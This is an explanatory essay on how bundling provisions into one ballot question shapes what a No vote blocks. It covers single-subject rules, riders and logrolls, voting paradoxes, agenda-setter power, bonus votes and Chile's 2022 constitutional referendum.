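# Bundling, single-subject rules and the granularity of popular vetoes

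## Packages, provisions and what a No vote blocks

When citizens vote on a law, they can usually answer only Yes or No to the whole text. Someone who dislikes one clause has to either accept it or reject the entire law. What a No vote blocks therefore depends on which provisions the drafters combined, and on whether anyone can separate them before the vote.

In 1988 Californians voted on Proposition 104, a 122-page proposal on car insurance. According to Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, it would have set up a no-fault scheme, barred most damages for non-economic harm, capped lawyers' fees, controlled some insurance rates and authorised a discount for good drivers. A driver who wanted the discount but not the cap on fees had a single vote to cast on all of it. (The measure failed.)

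Complaints about bundled laws are much older than the ballot initiative. *Chaos, Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2006) traces them to Rome, which in 98 B.C. banned laws combining unrelated provisions because lawmakers had learned to pass unpopular measures by attaching them to popular ones. In 1695, a committee of the Privy Council, the body in London that reviewed colonial laws, objected that Massachusetts was passing unrelated acts "joined together under ye same title", which meant London could not void the bad ones without also voiding the good ones.

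### The basic terms

A *provision* is a part of a law that could be enacted or removed by itself, such as the good-driver discount in Proposition 104. A *package* is several provisions that people must accept or reject in a single vote, as Californians had to do with Proposition 104. An *omnibus bill* is one bill that joins many measures, often on unrelated matters. Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* mentions a US spending bill of November 2004 into which an unknown lawmaker or aide had slipped a provision letting two committee chairmen look at any American's tax returns.

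Citizens meet packages in two main kinds of vote. An *initiative* is a law or constitutional amendment that citizens propose by petition and decide by vote, such as Proposition 104. A *popular veto* is a vote, usually forced by petition, in which citizens can reject a law that the legislature has passed. Ballotpedia's *Veto referendum* lists "people's veto", "citizen's veto" and "statute referendum" as other names for it, and reports that 23 US states allow it. In Maine, according to the Legislature's *People's Veto* page, opponents of a new non-emergency law have until 90 days after the legislature adjourns to file a petition. The law is then on hold until the vote, and it takes effect only if a majority ratifies it.

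Voters often veto laws that reach them in a referendum. In Oregon, they rejected the law in 42 of the 66 referendums held before the May 2026 vote on a transportation law, according to Maldonado's *Oregon voters reject most laws in referendums*.

An *agenda setter* decides what goes into a proposal that others may only accept or reject, as the sponsors who wrote Proposition 104 did. The term is used in a line of work that goes back to *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In that paper's model, voters choose between the setter's proposal and a fallback, which takes effect if the proposal fails. The setter does not control the fallback, which the law generally fixes in advance, for example at zero spending or last year's spending.

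A No vote brings the old law back, so it also undoes whatever the new law had improved. Full repeal by lawmakers has the same effect. In January 2026, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek called on lawmakers to repeal the transportation law. Stark, a leader of the petition against parts of the law, objected that full repeal would "gut the good parts of the bill". According to the Cascade Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, Stark complained that repeal would bring back road tolling and drop an audit of the state's transport department.

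That dispute was about *granularity*, the size of the smallest piece a veto can remove. The petition targeted five sections of the law, so it was finer-grained than the repeal Kotek proposed. The dispute also depended on *severability*, whether the rest of a law stays in force after part of it is removed. If a court strikes down a cap on fees but leaves the rest of an insurance law in force, it has treated the cap as severable.

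### From whole texts to single words

Existing vetoes run from very coarse to very fine.

| Smallest piece | What one veto removes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | An entire constitution | Chile's draft constitution of 2022 |
| Package law | One statute that joins several reforms | Switzerland's 2019 law on corporate tax and pensions |
| Single subject | All the provisions on one matter | Initiatives in US states with a single-subject rule |
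| Section | Chosen sections, while the rest stands | Oregon's transportation law in 2026 |
| Budget item | One item of spending | The line-item veto of many US governors |
| Word | A few words, or one | Wisconsin's partial veto; Italy's repeal referendums |

A *single-subject rule* requires a bill or ballot measure to deal with only one subject. Ohio's constitution has a typical one for bills, which the Ohio Legislative Service Commission describes as a guard against logrolling and riders. The Swiss and wider European counterpart for popular votes is called *unity of subject matter*. A *line-item veto* is an executive's power to strike parts of a bill, usually spending items, and sign the rest. This power and Wisconsin's partial veto belong to governors rather than voters, but their long use shows what happens when someone can reject small parts of a law.

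The steps on this scale differ in kind as well as in size. Sections and words can be identified in the text of a law, but its subject depends on how someone describes it. Gilbert quotes a California judge's remark that almost any two measures share a subject if it is defined abstractly enough. Deleting individual words raises a different problem because it can reverse a law as well as trim it, as when striking "not" from "shall not build" turns a ban into a duty.

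### Who cuts, who may ask, and what happens to the rest

Any veto on this scale reflects choices about who decides what goes in the package, who may demand a vote on part of it, and what happens to the rest if that part is rejected.

A proposer can gain a great deal from choosing how policies are grouped into bills. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) describes a proposer who wants to pass three policies, on education, gun control and taxes, through a body of three voters. Each voter gains 3 from a different policy and loses 2 from each of the others. In separate votes, every policy fails 2 to 1. If the proposer combines education and gun control, two voters come out 1 ahead and the bill passes, but taxes then fail alone. A single bill with all three policies would leave each voter 1 behind, so everybody would vote No. The proposer's best move is to cut each policy in half and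 write three bills, each combining halves of two different policies. Each bill benefits two voters and passes. All three policies then become law in full, and every voter ends up 1 behind, the same result they would all have rejected in a single bill.

The power to demand a vote on a part is a check on this, and legislators often have it. Under the standard rules of order that Gilbert cites, a member can move to divide a question whose parts could each stand alone. A voter in a polling booth has no such motion. In *Carney v. Attorney General* (2006), a case about an initiative against betting on dog races, the highest court of Massachusetts observed that voters have no meaningful way to "sort out" their mixed feelings short of voting the whole measure up or down. (Marshfield, who quotes the passage, thinks the court made far too much of it.)

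So the question put to voters has to be divided before the ballot paper is printed. Petitioners can do this in Oregon, where the Oregon Secretary of State defines a referendum as a vote on any non-emergency act "or portion" of one. Elsewhere it is mostly left to judges. In a later article, Cooter and Gilbert offer judges a test based on *separable preferences*, which a voter has when their view of one provision does not depend on whether another passes. Somebody who wants a new bus service only if the tax to fund it also passes does not have separable preferences about the two. Under this test, provisions belong in separate questions if voters' preferences about them are separable, but the bus service and its tax may share one.

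Keeping the rest of the law in force protects people who have relied on it and seems the modest option, but Gilbert identifies two problems. If a court merely removes an improper addition, whoever attached it has lost nothing and can try again with the next bill. And if one side supported the law only in exchange for the part that was removed, the other side keeps its gains without giving anything in return. Voiding the whole law takes up more time, but it at least lets the parties start over without distorting their bargain.

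### Logrolling and riding

Whether removing part of a package does harm depends a good deal on how that part got in. *Logrolling* means combining proposals that each have only minority support, so that their supporters together form a majority. *Riding* means attaching an unpopular provision, a *rider*, to a popular one so that it passes. Many lawyers treat riding as a kind of logrolling, but Gilbert argues that the two differ because only logrolling involves exchange.

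Gilbert's logroll has three legislators and three unrelated policies. Each legislator gains 20 units from a favourite policy and loses 2 from one of the others and 3 from the last. In separate votes each policy fails, 2 to 1. Joined in one bill, the three policies leave each legislator 15 units ahead, and the bill passes unanimously. Everyone has given something and received something. (Logrolls can also do great damage to people outside the deal, so the exchange alone does not make them good.)

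Suppose three voting blocs of equal size each value a road repair proposal at +3. The drafters add a rider, a tax exemption for one industry, which is worth −2 to each of the first two blocs and +1 to the third. With no new law, every bloc stays at zero. The package therefore leaves every bloc better off than no new law, since the first two gain 1 each and the third gains 4.

| Proposal | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Total | Result |
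|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road repair alone | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 | Passes 3 to 0 |
| Exemption alone | −2 | −2 | +1 | −3 | Fails 2 to 1 |
| Both as a package | +1 | +1 | +4 | +6 | Passes 3 to 0 |

The package wins every vote, even though the exemption would have lost by itself and adding it lowers the total benefit from 9 to 6. Blocs 1 and 2 get nothing in return for accepting the exemption, since the road repair would have passed anyway. The drafters could have added a more harmful rider, because the first two blocs will accept any rider that harms them by less than the 3 they gain from the roads.

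This would still be riding if the package had a higher total than road repair alone. If the exemption were worth 5 to the third bloc, the package would total 10, but the first two blocs would still be supporting something they oppose and getting nothing in return.

A rider survives only if its opponents cannot remove it. In legislatures, Gilbert explains, a committee can attach a rider and then bring the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which forbids amendments. Even where the rules allow amendments, members may not notice the rider, or may have no time to fight it at the end of a session. Voters are in an even weaker position because every initiative is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, according to Cooter and Gilbert, who add that a No vote may be final. If legislators reject a popular bill because of a rider, the bill will probably come back without it. But if an initiative's sponsors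 cared mainly about the rider, they have no reason to propose a clean version after voters reject it.

### Two opposite risks

A package can therefore carry into law a provision that a majority rejects. Marshfield finds this less alarming than many judges do. Marshfield argues that if voters approve a package after a properly contested campaign, a majority very likely prefers it to the existing law, trade-offs included, so a court that keeps it off the ballot leaves them with something they like less. That holds for the roads example, because all three blocs do better under the package than under no law. But two of the three would do better still with road repair alone, which the agenda setter kept off the ballot. Approval therefore shows that a majority preferred the package to the fallback, but not that voters wanted each part.

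Voting by parts has the opposite risk of destroying a bargain that a majority wants. Suppose the legislators in Gilbert's logroll pass their bill, and it then faces a popular veto by provision among voters who share their preferences. Each policy loses 2 to 1, and everyone falls from 15 to zero, though everyone preferred the bill to having nothing. If a petition struck down just one of the policies, the group that lost its favourite would end up at −5, worse off than with no law, while the other two groups would have 18 and 17. Groups that foresee this will hesitate to bargain or will want some protection first, which Gilbert counts among the disadvantages of splitting up a deal.

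The two situations have the same vote counts. Both packages pass 3 to 0, and the tax exemption and each logrolled policy fail 2 to 1 alone. Under Gilbert's test, judges instead ask whether a provision would win a separate vote if every legislator kept the promises made in the bargain. A logrolled provision would win, but a rider would not. Citizens, however, have made each other no promises, so they will judge each provision by whether it benefits them. A veto that lets them remove the tax exemption alone can therefore also let them break up the logroll.

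## Why a vote on the whole and votes on the parts can disagree

A vote on a package can contradict separate votes on its parts, even when nobody has struck a deal or slipped in a provision. This can happen with only five voters and three provisions.

### Every part passes and the whole fails

Suppose a town votes on a law to build a library, a bypass and a swimming pool. Three of the five voters want one project each, and the other two want all three. Each voter cares equally about all three projects.

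| Voter | Library | Bypass | Pool | Whole law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 3 to 2 | Passes 3 to 2 | Passes 3 to 2 | Fails 3 to 2 |

In separate votes, every project wins. If the ballot offers only the whole law, passing it would give Voter 1 the library they want, but also a bypass and a pool they don't. Building nothing matches their views on two of the three projects, so they vote No. Voters 2 and 3 vote No for the same reason, and the law fails.

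*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) uses these five voters to illustrate *Anscombe's paradox*, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe introduced. In the paradox, most voters each disagree with the majority decision on more than half of the issues.

*Ostrogorski's paradox* is broader. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) defines it as any case in which the combination that wins in separate votes would lose a head-to-head vote against some other combination, which need not be its exact opposite. If the town's law also included street lights and a bus shelter, which all five voters want, voters 1 to 3 would each like three of the five provisions, and the law would pass unanimously. Yet all three would prefer a law with only the lights and the shelter, because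 it matches their views on four of the five provisions. A majority would therefore vote to drop the library, the bypass and the pool together, even though a majority would vote to keep each of them in a separate vote.

Majority preferences in the original example form a cycle. Starting from nothing, three voters out of five want to build the library. Once the town has a library, three want to add the bypass, and then three want to add the pool. With all three projects approved, three voters would rather cancel them all. Every combination therefore loses to some other one. Baharav and colleagues prove more generally that, if voters agree on how important each issue is, only the combination that separate votes would choose can avoid losing to any other, so if that combination loses, every combination does.

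It isn't obvious which result the town should prefer. Nine of the fifteen opinions in the table favour building, so separate votes satisfy more opinions. But they leave three of the five people with a town they like less than the one they had.

The example depends on voters caring equally about every project. If each of the first three voters valued their own project at 3 and lost only 1 from each of the others, each would gain 1 overall from the whole law, and it would pass 5 to 0. Real voters do differ in what matters to them, which can make the conflict better or worse. Baharav and colleagues show that when all voters share the same weights, there is always a combination that avoids majority opposition and follows the separate majorities on more than half of the total weight. This is no longer guaranteed when voters have even two different sets of weights.

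Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities on the separate issues average at least three-quarters, a result that Constantinescu and Wattenhofer credit to Wagner. For the paradox to occur, more than half of the voters must each disagree with more than half of the decisions, so more than a quarter of all opinions must be on the losing side. If the majorities average at least three-quarters, at most a quarter of opinions can be on that side. The town's majorities average only 60%. The paradox also cannot occur if voters are similar enough that every pair differs on less than about 41% of the issues.

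With narrow majorities, though, the conflict can be extreme. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis (2023), in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, construct a group of seven voters and nine issues in which seven of the issues have majority support, yet all seven voters reject the package because each likes four of the issues and dislikes five. A package's heavy defeat is therefore weak evidence of how many of its provisions were unpopular.

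A drafter who knew this might look for a compromise that stays close to the separate majorities but still wins. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) shows that some combination with majority support always follows the separate majorities on just over half of the issues (2 out of 3, or 11 out of 20), and that for some electorates no such combination follows them on more. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer add a fast method for finding a combination that meets this guarantee. They also prove that checking whether a closer one exists is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the number of issues grows.

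In the town, dropping the pool is enough. Voters 1 and 2 then agree with two of the three decisions, one of which is leaving out the pool. Voters 4 and 5 also agree with two, so the plan beats its exact opposite 4 to 1. But in a popular veto the alternative is the old law, under which there is no pool either. Compared with the old law, the smaller plan gives Voters 1 and 2 one project they want and one they don't, so they have no reason to vote either way, and it passes only 2 to 1. The mathematical guarantee covers a choice between a plan and its exact opposite, and it doesn't directly apply to a choice between a plan and the status quo.

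### Every part fails and the whole passes

The opposite conflict can arise only if voters care more about some things than others. Suppose there are three blocs of equal size, each with its own project. Each project is worth 5 to its own bloc and leaves each of the others worse off by 2. As in Gilbert's logroll, all three projects fail in separate votes, but a package of all three benefits every bloc. Here each bloc gains 5 from its own project and loses 4 from the other two, a net gain of 1.

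If the gain falls from 5 to 3 and Blocs 1 and 2 write a bill that contains only their own projects, each of them comes out 1 ahead and Bloc 3 loses 4.

| Proposal | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1's project alone, gain of 5 | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 | Fails 2 to 1 |
| All three projects, gain of 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | Passes 3 to 0 |
| Bloc 1's project alone, gain of 3 | +3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | Fails 2 to 1 |
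| Projects of Blocs 1 and 2, gain of 3 | +1 | +1 | −4 | −2 | Passes 2 to 1 |

Both packages are logrolls. The three-way deal helps every bloc, while the two-way deal takes more from Bloc 3 than it gives to the other two. Each project costs each of the other two blocs 2, so a pair of blocs can profit from a joint bill whenever each project is worth more than 2 to its own bloc. But a project benefits the group as a whole only if it is worth more than 4 to its own bloc, the total cost to the other two. If the projects are worth between 2 and 4, a majority can pass a bill that makes the group poorer.

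Even the good deal may not hold. With a gain of 5, Blocs 1 and 2 could leave out Bloc 3's project and each come out 3 ahead instead of 1. Bloc 3 would lose 4, and the total gain would fall from 3 to 2. So a bloc may be left out even when every project is worth having.

A veto by provision would destroy the three-way deal's total gain of 3, but it would also prevent the two-way deal's loss of 2. These two logrolls differ only in how much people care, but a Yes or No vote records only which side a voter is on.

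Reversing the signs produces a case where separate votes leave every bloc worse off. Suppose each of three projects gives two blocs a gain of 1 and the third a loss of 3, with a different bloc losing each time. Every project passes 2 to 1, so each bloc gains 1 twice and loses 3 once, for a net loss of 1. All three blocs would have voted against the projects as a package.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, consider every rule that treats voters alike and decides each proposal separately by the same method. With three or more proposals, or with an even number of voters, no such rule can guarantee that it will avoid an outcome that everybody likes less than some alternative. Majority voting gives that guarantee only with exactly two proposals and an odd number of voters. The theorem allows voters to have any strengths of preference, so it shows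 that such outcomes can happen but not how often. Splitting a law into its provisions can therefore do harm even when no voter sees any connection between them.

### Spending without the tax

Voters often do see a connection, and then a separate vote on each provision asks them something they can't properly answer. Suppose a law would spend money on a bus service and raise a tax to pay for it. Leaving aside the odd possibility of the tax without the buses, three blocs of equal size rank the outcomes like this:

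| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Vote on spending | Vote on tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Neither | Spending alone | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Neither | Both | Spending alone | No | No |
| 3 | Spending alone | Both | Neither | Yes | No |

If each bloc votes for its first choice, the spending passes 2 to 1 and the tax fails 2 to 1. The town gets a bus service with no money to run it. Two of the three blocs rank this outcome last, so it would lose a head-to-head vote against any alternative, including having both measures or neither. Such an outcome is called a *Condorcet loser*. A vote on the package would have avoided it, because Blocs 1 and 3 prefer both measures to neither.

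Bloc 1 wants the buses only if the tax passes, and Bloc 2 would accept the tax if it knew the buses were coming anyway. Both blocs voted reasonably, but the ballot did not let them make their vote on one provision conditional on the result of the other. Such preferences are *nonseparable*, which is why the two provisions could share a question under Cooter and Gilbert's test. Oregon's 2026 referendum presented voters with a real split between spending and taxes.

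Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, give the example of two proposals, one for longer prison sentences and one for new prisons. A voter who thinks the jails are already too full may want both, but would rather have neither than longer sentences alone. Another voter may like two bond issues equally but want only one, because passing both would hurt the state's credit. There are 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes of two proposals, and in only 8 of them a voter's view of each proposal does not depend on whether the other passes. With three proposals, the share falls to 384 out of 40,320, less than 1%.

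Those percentages exaggerate the problem because they count every ranking as equally likely. Most people do not have strange rankings, and Jones and colleagues cite research that found separable preferences more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare for families with children. Concern about cost is more likely to make preferences nonseparable. In *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011) model voters who care about the total bill and find that their preferences are nonseparable in all but the most extreme cases.

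Separate votes can produce an even worse result than an unfunded bus service. *Trouble in Direct Democracy*, a textbook chapter, describes three roommates voting separately on whether to buy a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Each wants a different pair, and each believes they can't afford all three. Each purchase gets two Yes votes, so they buy all three. Each roommate may rank that outcome below the seven others, including buying nothing.

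### Voting in sets, in sequence or by agreement

Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, prove that majority votes on separate questions can fail in all these ways when some voters have nonseparable preferences. The result may be a Condorcet loser or, as with the roommates, an outcome that everyone ranks last. They report a vote on the Internet in which one of these failures occurred, and compare three remedies, which the bus example can illustrate.

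*Set-wise voting* asks people to choose among complete outcomes instead of answering each question separately. In the bus example, if each bloc can name only one outcome, the result is a three-way tie, and a few more voters in Bloc 3 would make "spending alone" win. Rankings work better here. Under the Borda count, with 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, "both" gets 4 points, "neither" gets 3 and "spending alone" gets 2. Putting whole outcomes on the ballot is therefore not enough, because the result also depends on how the votes are counted.

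In *sequential voting*, people decide one question and learn the result before they vote on the next. If the town votes on spending first, it passes 2 to 1. Bloc 2 now knows the buses are coming and would rather pay for them than not, so the tax passes too. The last vote in a sequence is a choice between two complete outcomes, so a Condorcet loser can't win.

The order still matters. If the town votes on the tax first and each bloc again follows its first choice, the tax fails. Blocs 1 and 2 then vote down the spending, and the town gets neither. Whoever sets the order has some power over the result. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* also gives an example with three proposals in which a majority prefers the result of voting on everything at once, and points out that repeated elections take time and money.

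*Vote trading* would work too. Bloc 2 could promise to support the tax, or Bloc 1 could promise to oppose the spending. Both blocs prefer either result to an unfunded bus service, so they have good reason to make a deal, even if each wants the other to switch. Lacy and Niou find that vote trading and sequential voting both prevent Condorcet losers and outcomes that everyone ranks last.

They conclude that legislatures, where members can trade and vote in stages, handle connected questions better than referendums do. They argue that referendums increase participation but lower its quality. This criticism is fair when voters decide connected questions in separate, simultaneous votes, but it's weaker against a popular veto of a whole law. With a veto, the legislature has already decided that the buses and the tax belong together, and voters only choose between that combination and the old law.

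### A combination that nobody voted for

Separate votes can produce a combination of results that very few people chose. In 1990, Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions at once. Brams and colleagues used the ballots of almost 1.7 million voters in Los Angeles County to study three environmental measures: one to buy and protect forests, one to fund water projects and one to fund parks. In the county, the forest and parks measures won and the water measure narrowly lost.

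Only 5.9% of these voters had chosen that combination. About 25.8% voted Yes on all three, and 25.3% voted No on all three. Across all 28 propositions, no voter who answered every question was on the winning side every time. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) later named this *the paradox of multiple elections*.

Brams and colleagues consider the environmental result a dubious compromise, but the 5.9% figure is weaker evidence for that than it looks. Someone who voted Yes on all three measures may have been content to win two. The actual result differs from Yes on all three only on the water measure, which more of the county's voters opposed than supported. If preferences were separable, the actual result would therefore also have won a head-to-head vote against Yes on all three. The result was bad only if enough voters wanted the measures to pass or fail together, and the ballots don't show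 whether they did. For the full list of 28 questions, Brams and colleagues themselves say that a winning combination with no votes is unsurprising, because there are about 268 million possible combinations of answers.

The number of possible laws is also the main objection to letting people vote on combinations directly, because it doubles with each extra provision. Three provisions give 8 possible laws, ten give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. With 50 combinations to a page, a ballot paper for a law with twenty provisions would need nearly 21,000 pages, and hardly any voter could rank even a small fraction of the combinations.

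Ballots with conditional questions have the same problem. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* describes a *contingent ballot*, on which voters considering two proposals answer three questions: whether to approve the first, whether to approve the second if the first passes, and whether to approve the second if the first fails. Three proposals would require seven questions, and twenty would require 1,048,575.

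Brams and colleagues therefore want to use combinations only for small groups of related proposals. They suggest that California could have divided its 28 propositions into about ten groups of two or three, and let voters rank the combinations in each group or approve as many as they liked. They estimate that voters would have faced about 60 to 90 options in all, which looks workable but tiring. But the official who decided which proposals were related would gain some of the agenda setter's power over the result.

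### How far an agenda setter can go

An agenda setter can add unpopular riders to a law only while enough voters still support the whole package. Suppose Voters 1 to 5 value a road repair at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units respectively, and the law needs three Yes votes. The setter wants to attach riders that each reduce the law's value to every voter by half a unit. Voter 3 is the *decisive voter*, because the law passes if and only if Voter 3 supports it.

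| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road repair alone | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +15 | Passes 5 to 0 |
| With two riders | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +10 | Passes 4 to 0 |
| With five riders | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | Passes 3 to 2 |
| With seven riders | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | Fails 3 to 2 |

The setter does best by stopping at five riders, where Voter 3 is barely better off than with no law. A sixth would leave that voter with no reason to vote Yes. The five riders cancel most of the benefit of the roads, and two voters would be better off if the law had failed.

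A worse fallback lets the setter attach more riders. If a No vote also closed a bridge worth 2 to everyone, Voter 3 would lose 5 by rejecting the road repair and would accept nine riders. This is why the fallback matters so much in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

A veto by provision works well against this setter, because every rider would lose 5 to 0 and the road repair would pass 5 to 0. The threat of a vote on the whole law helps less, though it may make the setter cautious. A setter who isn't sure whether Voter 3 values the roads at 3 or at 2 risks losing the whole law by adding a fifth rider.

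With more issues, a setter can also choose how to divide them among several packages. Câmara and Eguia showed how a proposer can gain by slicing policies and recombining the pieces. Jones and colleagues study the same power when the setter can group issues but not slice them. In one example, three meat eaters, three vegetarians and one person who eats anything reject a pizza with every topping, 6 to 1. The seller then offers the meat toppings and the vegetable toppings in two separate votes. Both pass 4 to 3, because the person who eats anything votes with the meat eaters on one and the vegetarians on the other, so the group gets the pizza it rejected. When Jones and colleagues split random packages in two at random, this kind of complete reversal happened in roughly 3% to 9% of cases.

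Bundling has far more effect when someone chooses the groups deliberately. Researchers took answers to 11 policy questions from a 2020 survey of American voters and formed 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others. For each committee, they searched for the grouping of issues that would best suit an agenda setter who opposed the majority on every issue. In every committee, the setter could defeat the majority on most issues, usually 7 or 8 of the 11 and in one case 10.

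This is a worst case, because the setter knows every member's opinions, can group the issues in any way and faces voters who care equally about every issue. The researchers also excluded anyone who gave a neutral answer to any of the 11 questions, which left 844 of more than 8,000 people, and those 844 may not resemble the rest. They found that random grouping does fairly well on average, and that randomly splitting a package into more pieces usually improves the outcome. The results therefore give much more reason to worry about who groups the issues than about packages as such. They also suggest that dividing a law into a few large pieces offers little protection if its drafter chooses the divisions.

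In a referendum, the setter normally gets one attempt. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a legislature where the setter can make several proposals before a deadline, each put to a vote against the policy that the previous vote left in place. Suppose that for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter then always ends up with their favourite, even if the legislators foresee this. At each step, a majority votes Yes because they prefer the final outcome that would follow a Yes to the one that would follow a No.

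Bundling helps to create these conditions. Ali and colleagues show that adding payments or local spending projects to any policy question is enough to create them, and that three rounds then suffice under simple majority rule. Linking unrelated issues can have the same effect. The setter is usually constrained when a dispute covers one or two issues but almost never when it covers three or more, so the setter may gain by adding an issue that everybody thought was settled. The result depends on the deadline. In other models, where legislators can reopen a decision indefinitely, the setter has much less power.

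A popular veto comes after such a process and lets voters choose once between the new law and the old one. The vote stops the setter from leaving the decisive voter worse off than under the old law, but it cannot recover the benefits that riders have already used up, as the road repair example shows.

### Bonus votes

Packages have one advantage over separate votes in that they let people trade something they care little about for something they care about a lot. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, propose a way to keep this advantage without bundling. When several unrelated proposals are on the ballot, each voter gets one regular vote on every proposal and a single *bonus vote* to add to any one of them. Each proposal then passes or fails on its total votes, including bonus votes.

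Each of the three projects is worth 5 to its own bloc and leaves each of the other two blocs 2 worse off. Suppose each bloc also has a bonus vote that counts as much as two regular votes. Each bloc adds its bonus to its own project, which gets 3 votes in favour and 2 against. All three projects pass and every bloc ends up 1 ahead, as it did with the logroll, but nobody has to make a promise or write a package. A bloc would not gain by using its bonus to block another bloc's project, because its own project would then fail and it would finish 2 behind.

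If the projects are worth only 3, however, the same bonus passes all three again and leaves every bloc 1 behind. A bonus vote shows which project a bloc cares about most, but not by how much, so the value of the bonus has to be adjusted to the stakes. Casella and Gelman find that the best value depends on how much more voters typically care about their most important issue than about the average one. That difference is 2 when the three stakes are 5, 2 and 2, but only about 0.7 when they are 3, 2 and 2. With a bonus worth half a regular vote, each of the less valuable projects would get 1.5 votes against 2 and rightly fail.

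In Casella and Gelman's simplest model, a voter does best by casting the bonus vote on the issue that matters most to them and voting honestly on everything else. There is always some positive value of the bonus vote that makes voters better off on average than they would be under simple majority rule. Earlier laboratory experiments with small committees found that people cast more votes on the issues they cared about more.

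It is less clear how much an electorate of millions would gain. If supporters and opponents care equally strongly on average, the benefit per voter approaches zero as the electorate grows. The benefit lasts when voters are evenly split and one side cares more. Casella and Gelman consider this realistic because a study of more than 800 California propositions from 1912 to 1989 found that voters were typically evenly split on questions put to a popular vote.

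The scheme helps much less when provisions depend on each other. In the bus example, Bloc 1 could put its bonus on the tax or on the spending, but it still could not make its support for the buses conditional on the tax passing.

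## Chile 2022 and Iceland 2012, two ways to put a constitution to voters

On 4 September 2022, Chileans voted on a draft constitution of 388 articles, with only Approve and Reject on the ballot. In *Apruebo y rechazo en septiembre 2022*, Mascareño, Rozas and colleagues (2023) give the official result as 61.9% for Reject (about 7.9 million votes) and 38.1% for Approve (about 4.9 million), on a turnout of 85.9%. Fundación Jaime Guzmán (2022), a right-wing think tank, quotes the rule that the existing constitution would stay in force if voters rejected the draft. That constitution dates from 1980, during Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, though later governments have amended it many times.

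Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez report in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda* that about 96% of referendums on replacing a constitution succeed. Chile's 2022 referendum failed, although 78% of voters had asked for a new constitution in October 2020.

An elected convention of 155 members wrote the draft. Independents, most of them on the left, held 103 seats, and the right had too few seats to block anything. The draft declared Chile a *plurinational* state, meaning one made up of several nations, and allowed indigenous peoples their own justice systems. It also abolished the Senate, established a right to abortion and added many social rights.

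### Popular articles in an unpopular draft

About four months before the vote, the polling firm Cadem asked an online panel of 2,614 people about separate parts of the draft constitution. For several questions in Cadem's *La Opinión Pública frente a propuestas constitucionales* (2022), respondents chose between something close to the draft and an alternative.

| Matter | Closer to the draft | Alternative |
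|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | A plurinational state: 20% | One nation with several cultures: 74% |
| Regions | Autonomous regions and indigenous territories: 24% | A unitary but decentralised state: 67% |
| Congress | One main chamber and a weaker regional one: 35% | A lower house and a Senate: 53% |
| Housing | A detailed right to decent housing: 62% | A simple right to decent housing: 31% |
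| Water and mines | Temporary permits only: 59% | Ownership of concessions and rights: 36% |
| Animals | Recognise that they feel and protect them from abuse: 84% | Disagree: 10% |

So the draft combined provisions that most people wanted with others that most people opposed. This is less extreme than the town example of Anscombe's paradox, but the No vote still blocked some popular provisions. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the convention was still working on the text and people tend to agree with pleasant-sounding statements about animals.

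The single question also gave voters no way to choose a middle position on indigenous peoples. Most of the panel preferred one nation with several cultures. The draft went further than that, while the old constitution gave indigenous peoples no recognition, which *Indigenous Voices and Votes* describes as unique in Latin America.

After the vote, the Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a Chilean think tank, interviewed 1,441 people face to face and asked Reject voters to choose their two main reasons from a list (CEP, 2023). The most common was the way the convention's members had worked (33%), followed by fears that the draft would divide Chileans (26%) and hurt the economy (20%). Fewer chose the organisation of the state (16%), plurinationality (14%), social rights (13%) or the environment (1%). Only about a quarter of answers named a specific area of the draft's content. Some people who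 feared division were probably also thinking of plurinationality, since a few complained in their own words that it would split the country.

Voters could name articles they disliked, but these surveys can't establish how many people voted Reject because of each article. Only 47% of those who told CEP they had voted said they had chosen Reject, 15 points below the actual result of 62%. Most of the gap comes from people who would not name a side. Among those who did, 58% said Reject, but those who didn't may have had different reasons for their vote. CEP also held the interviews two to three months after the vote, when public explanations of the landslide may have influenced the answers. A poll taken before the vote and reported by El Maule Informa produced a different list, headed by the separate indigenous justice system (23.5%) and the abolition of the Senate together with a stronger lower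 house (22%).

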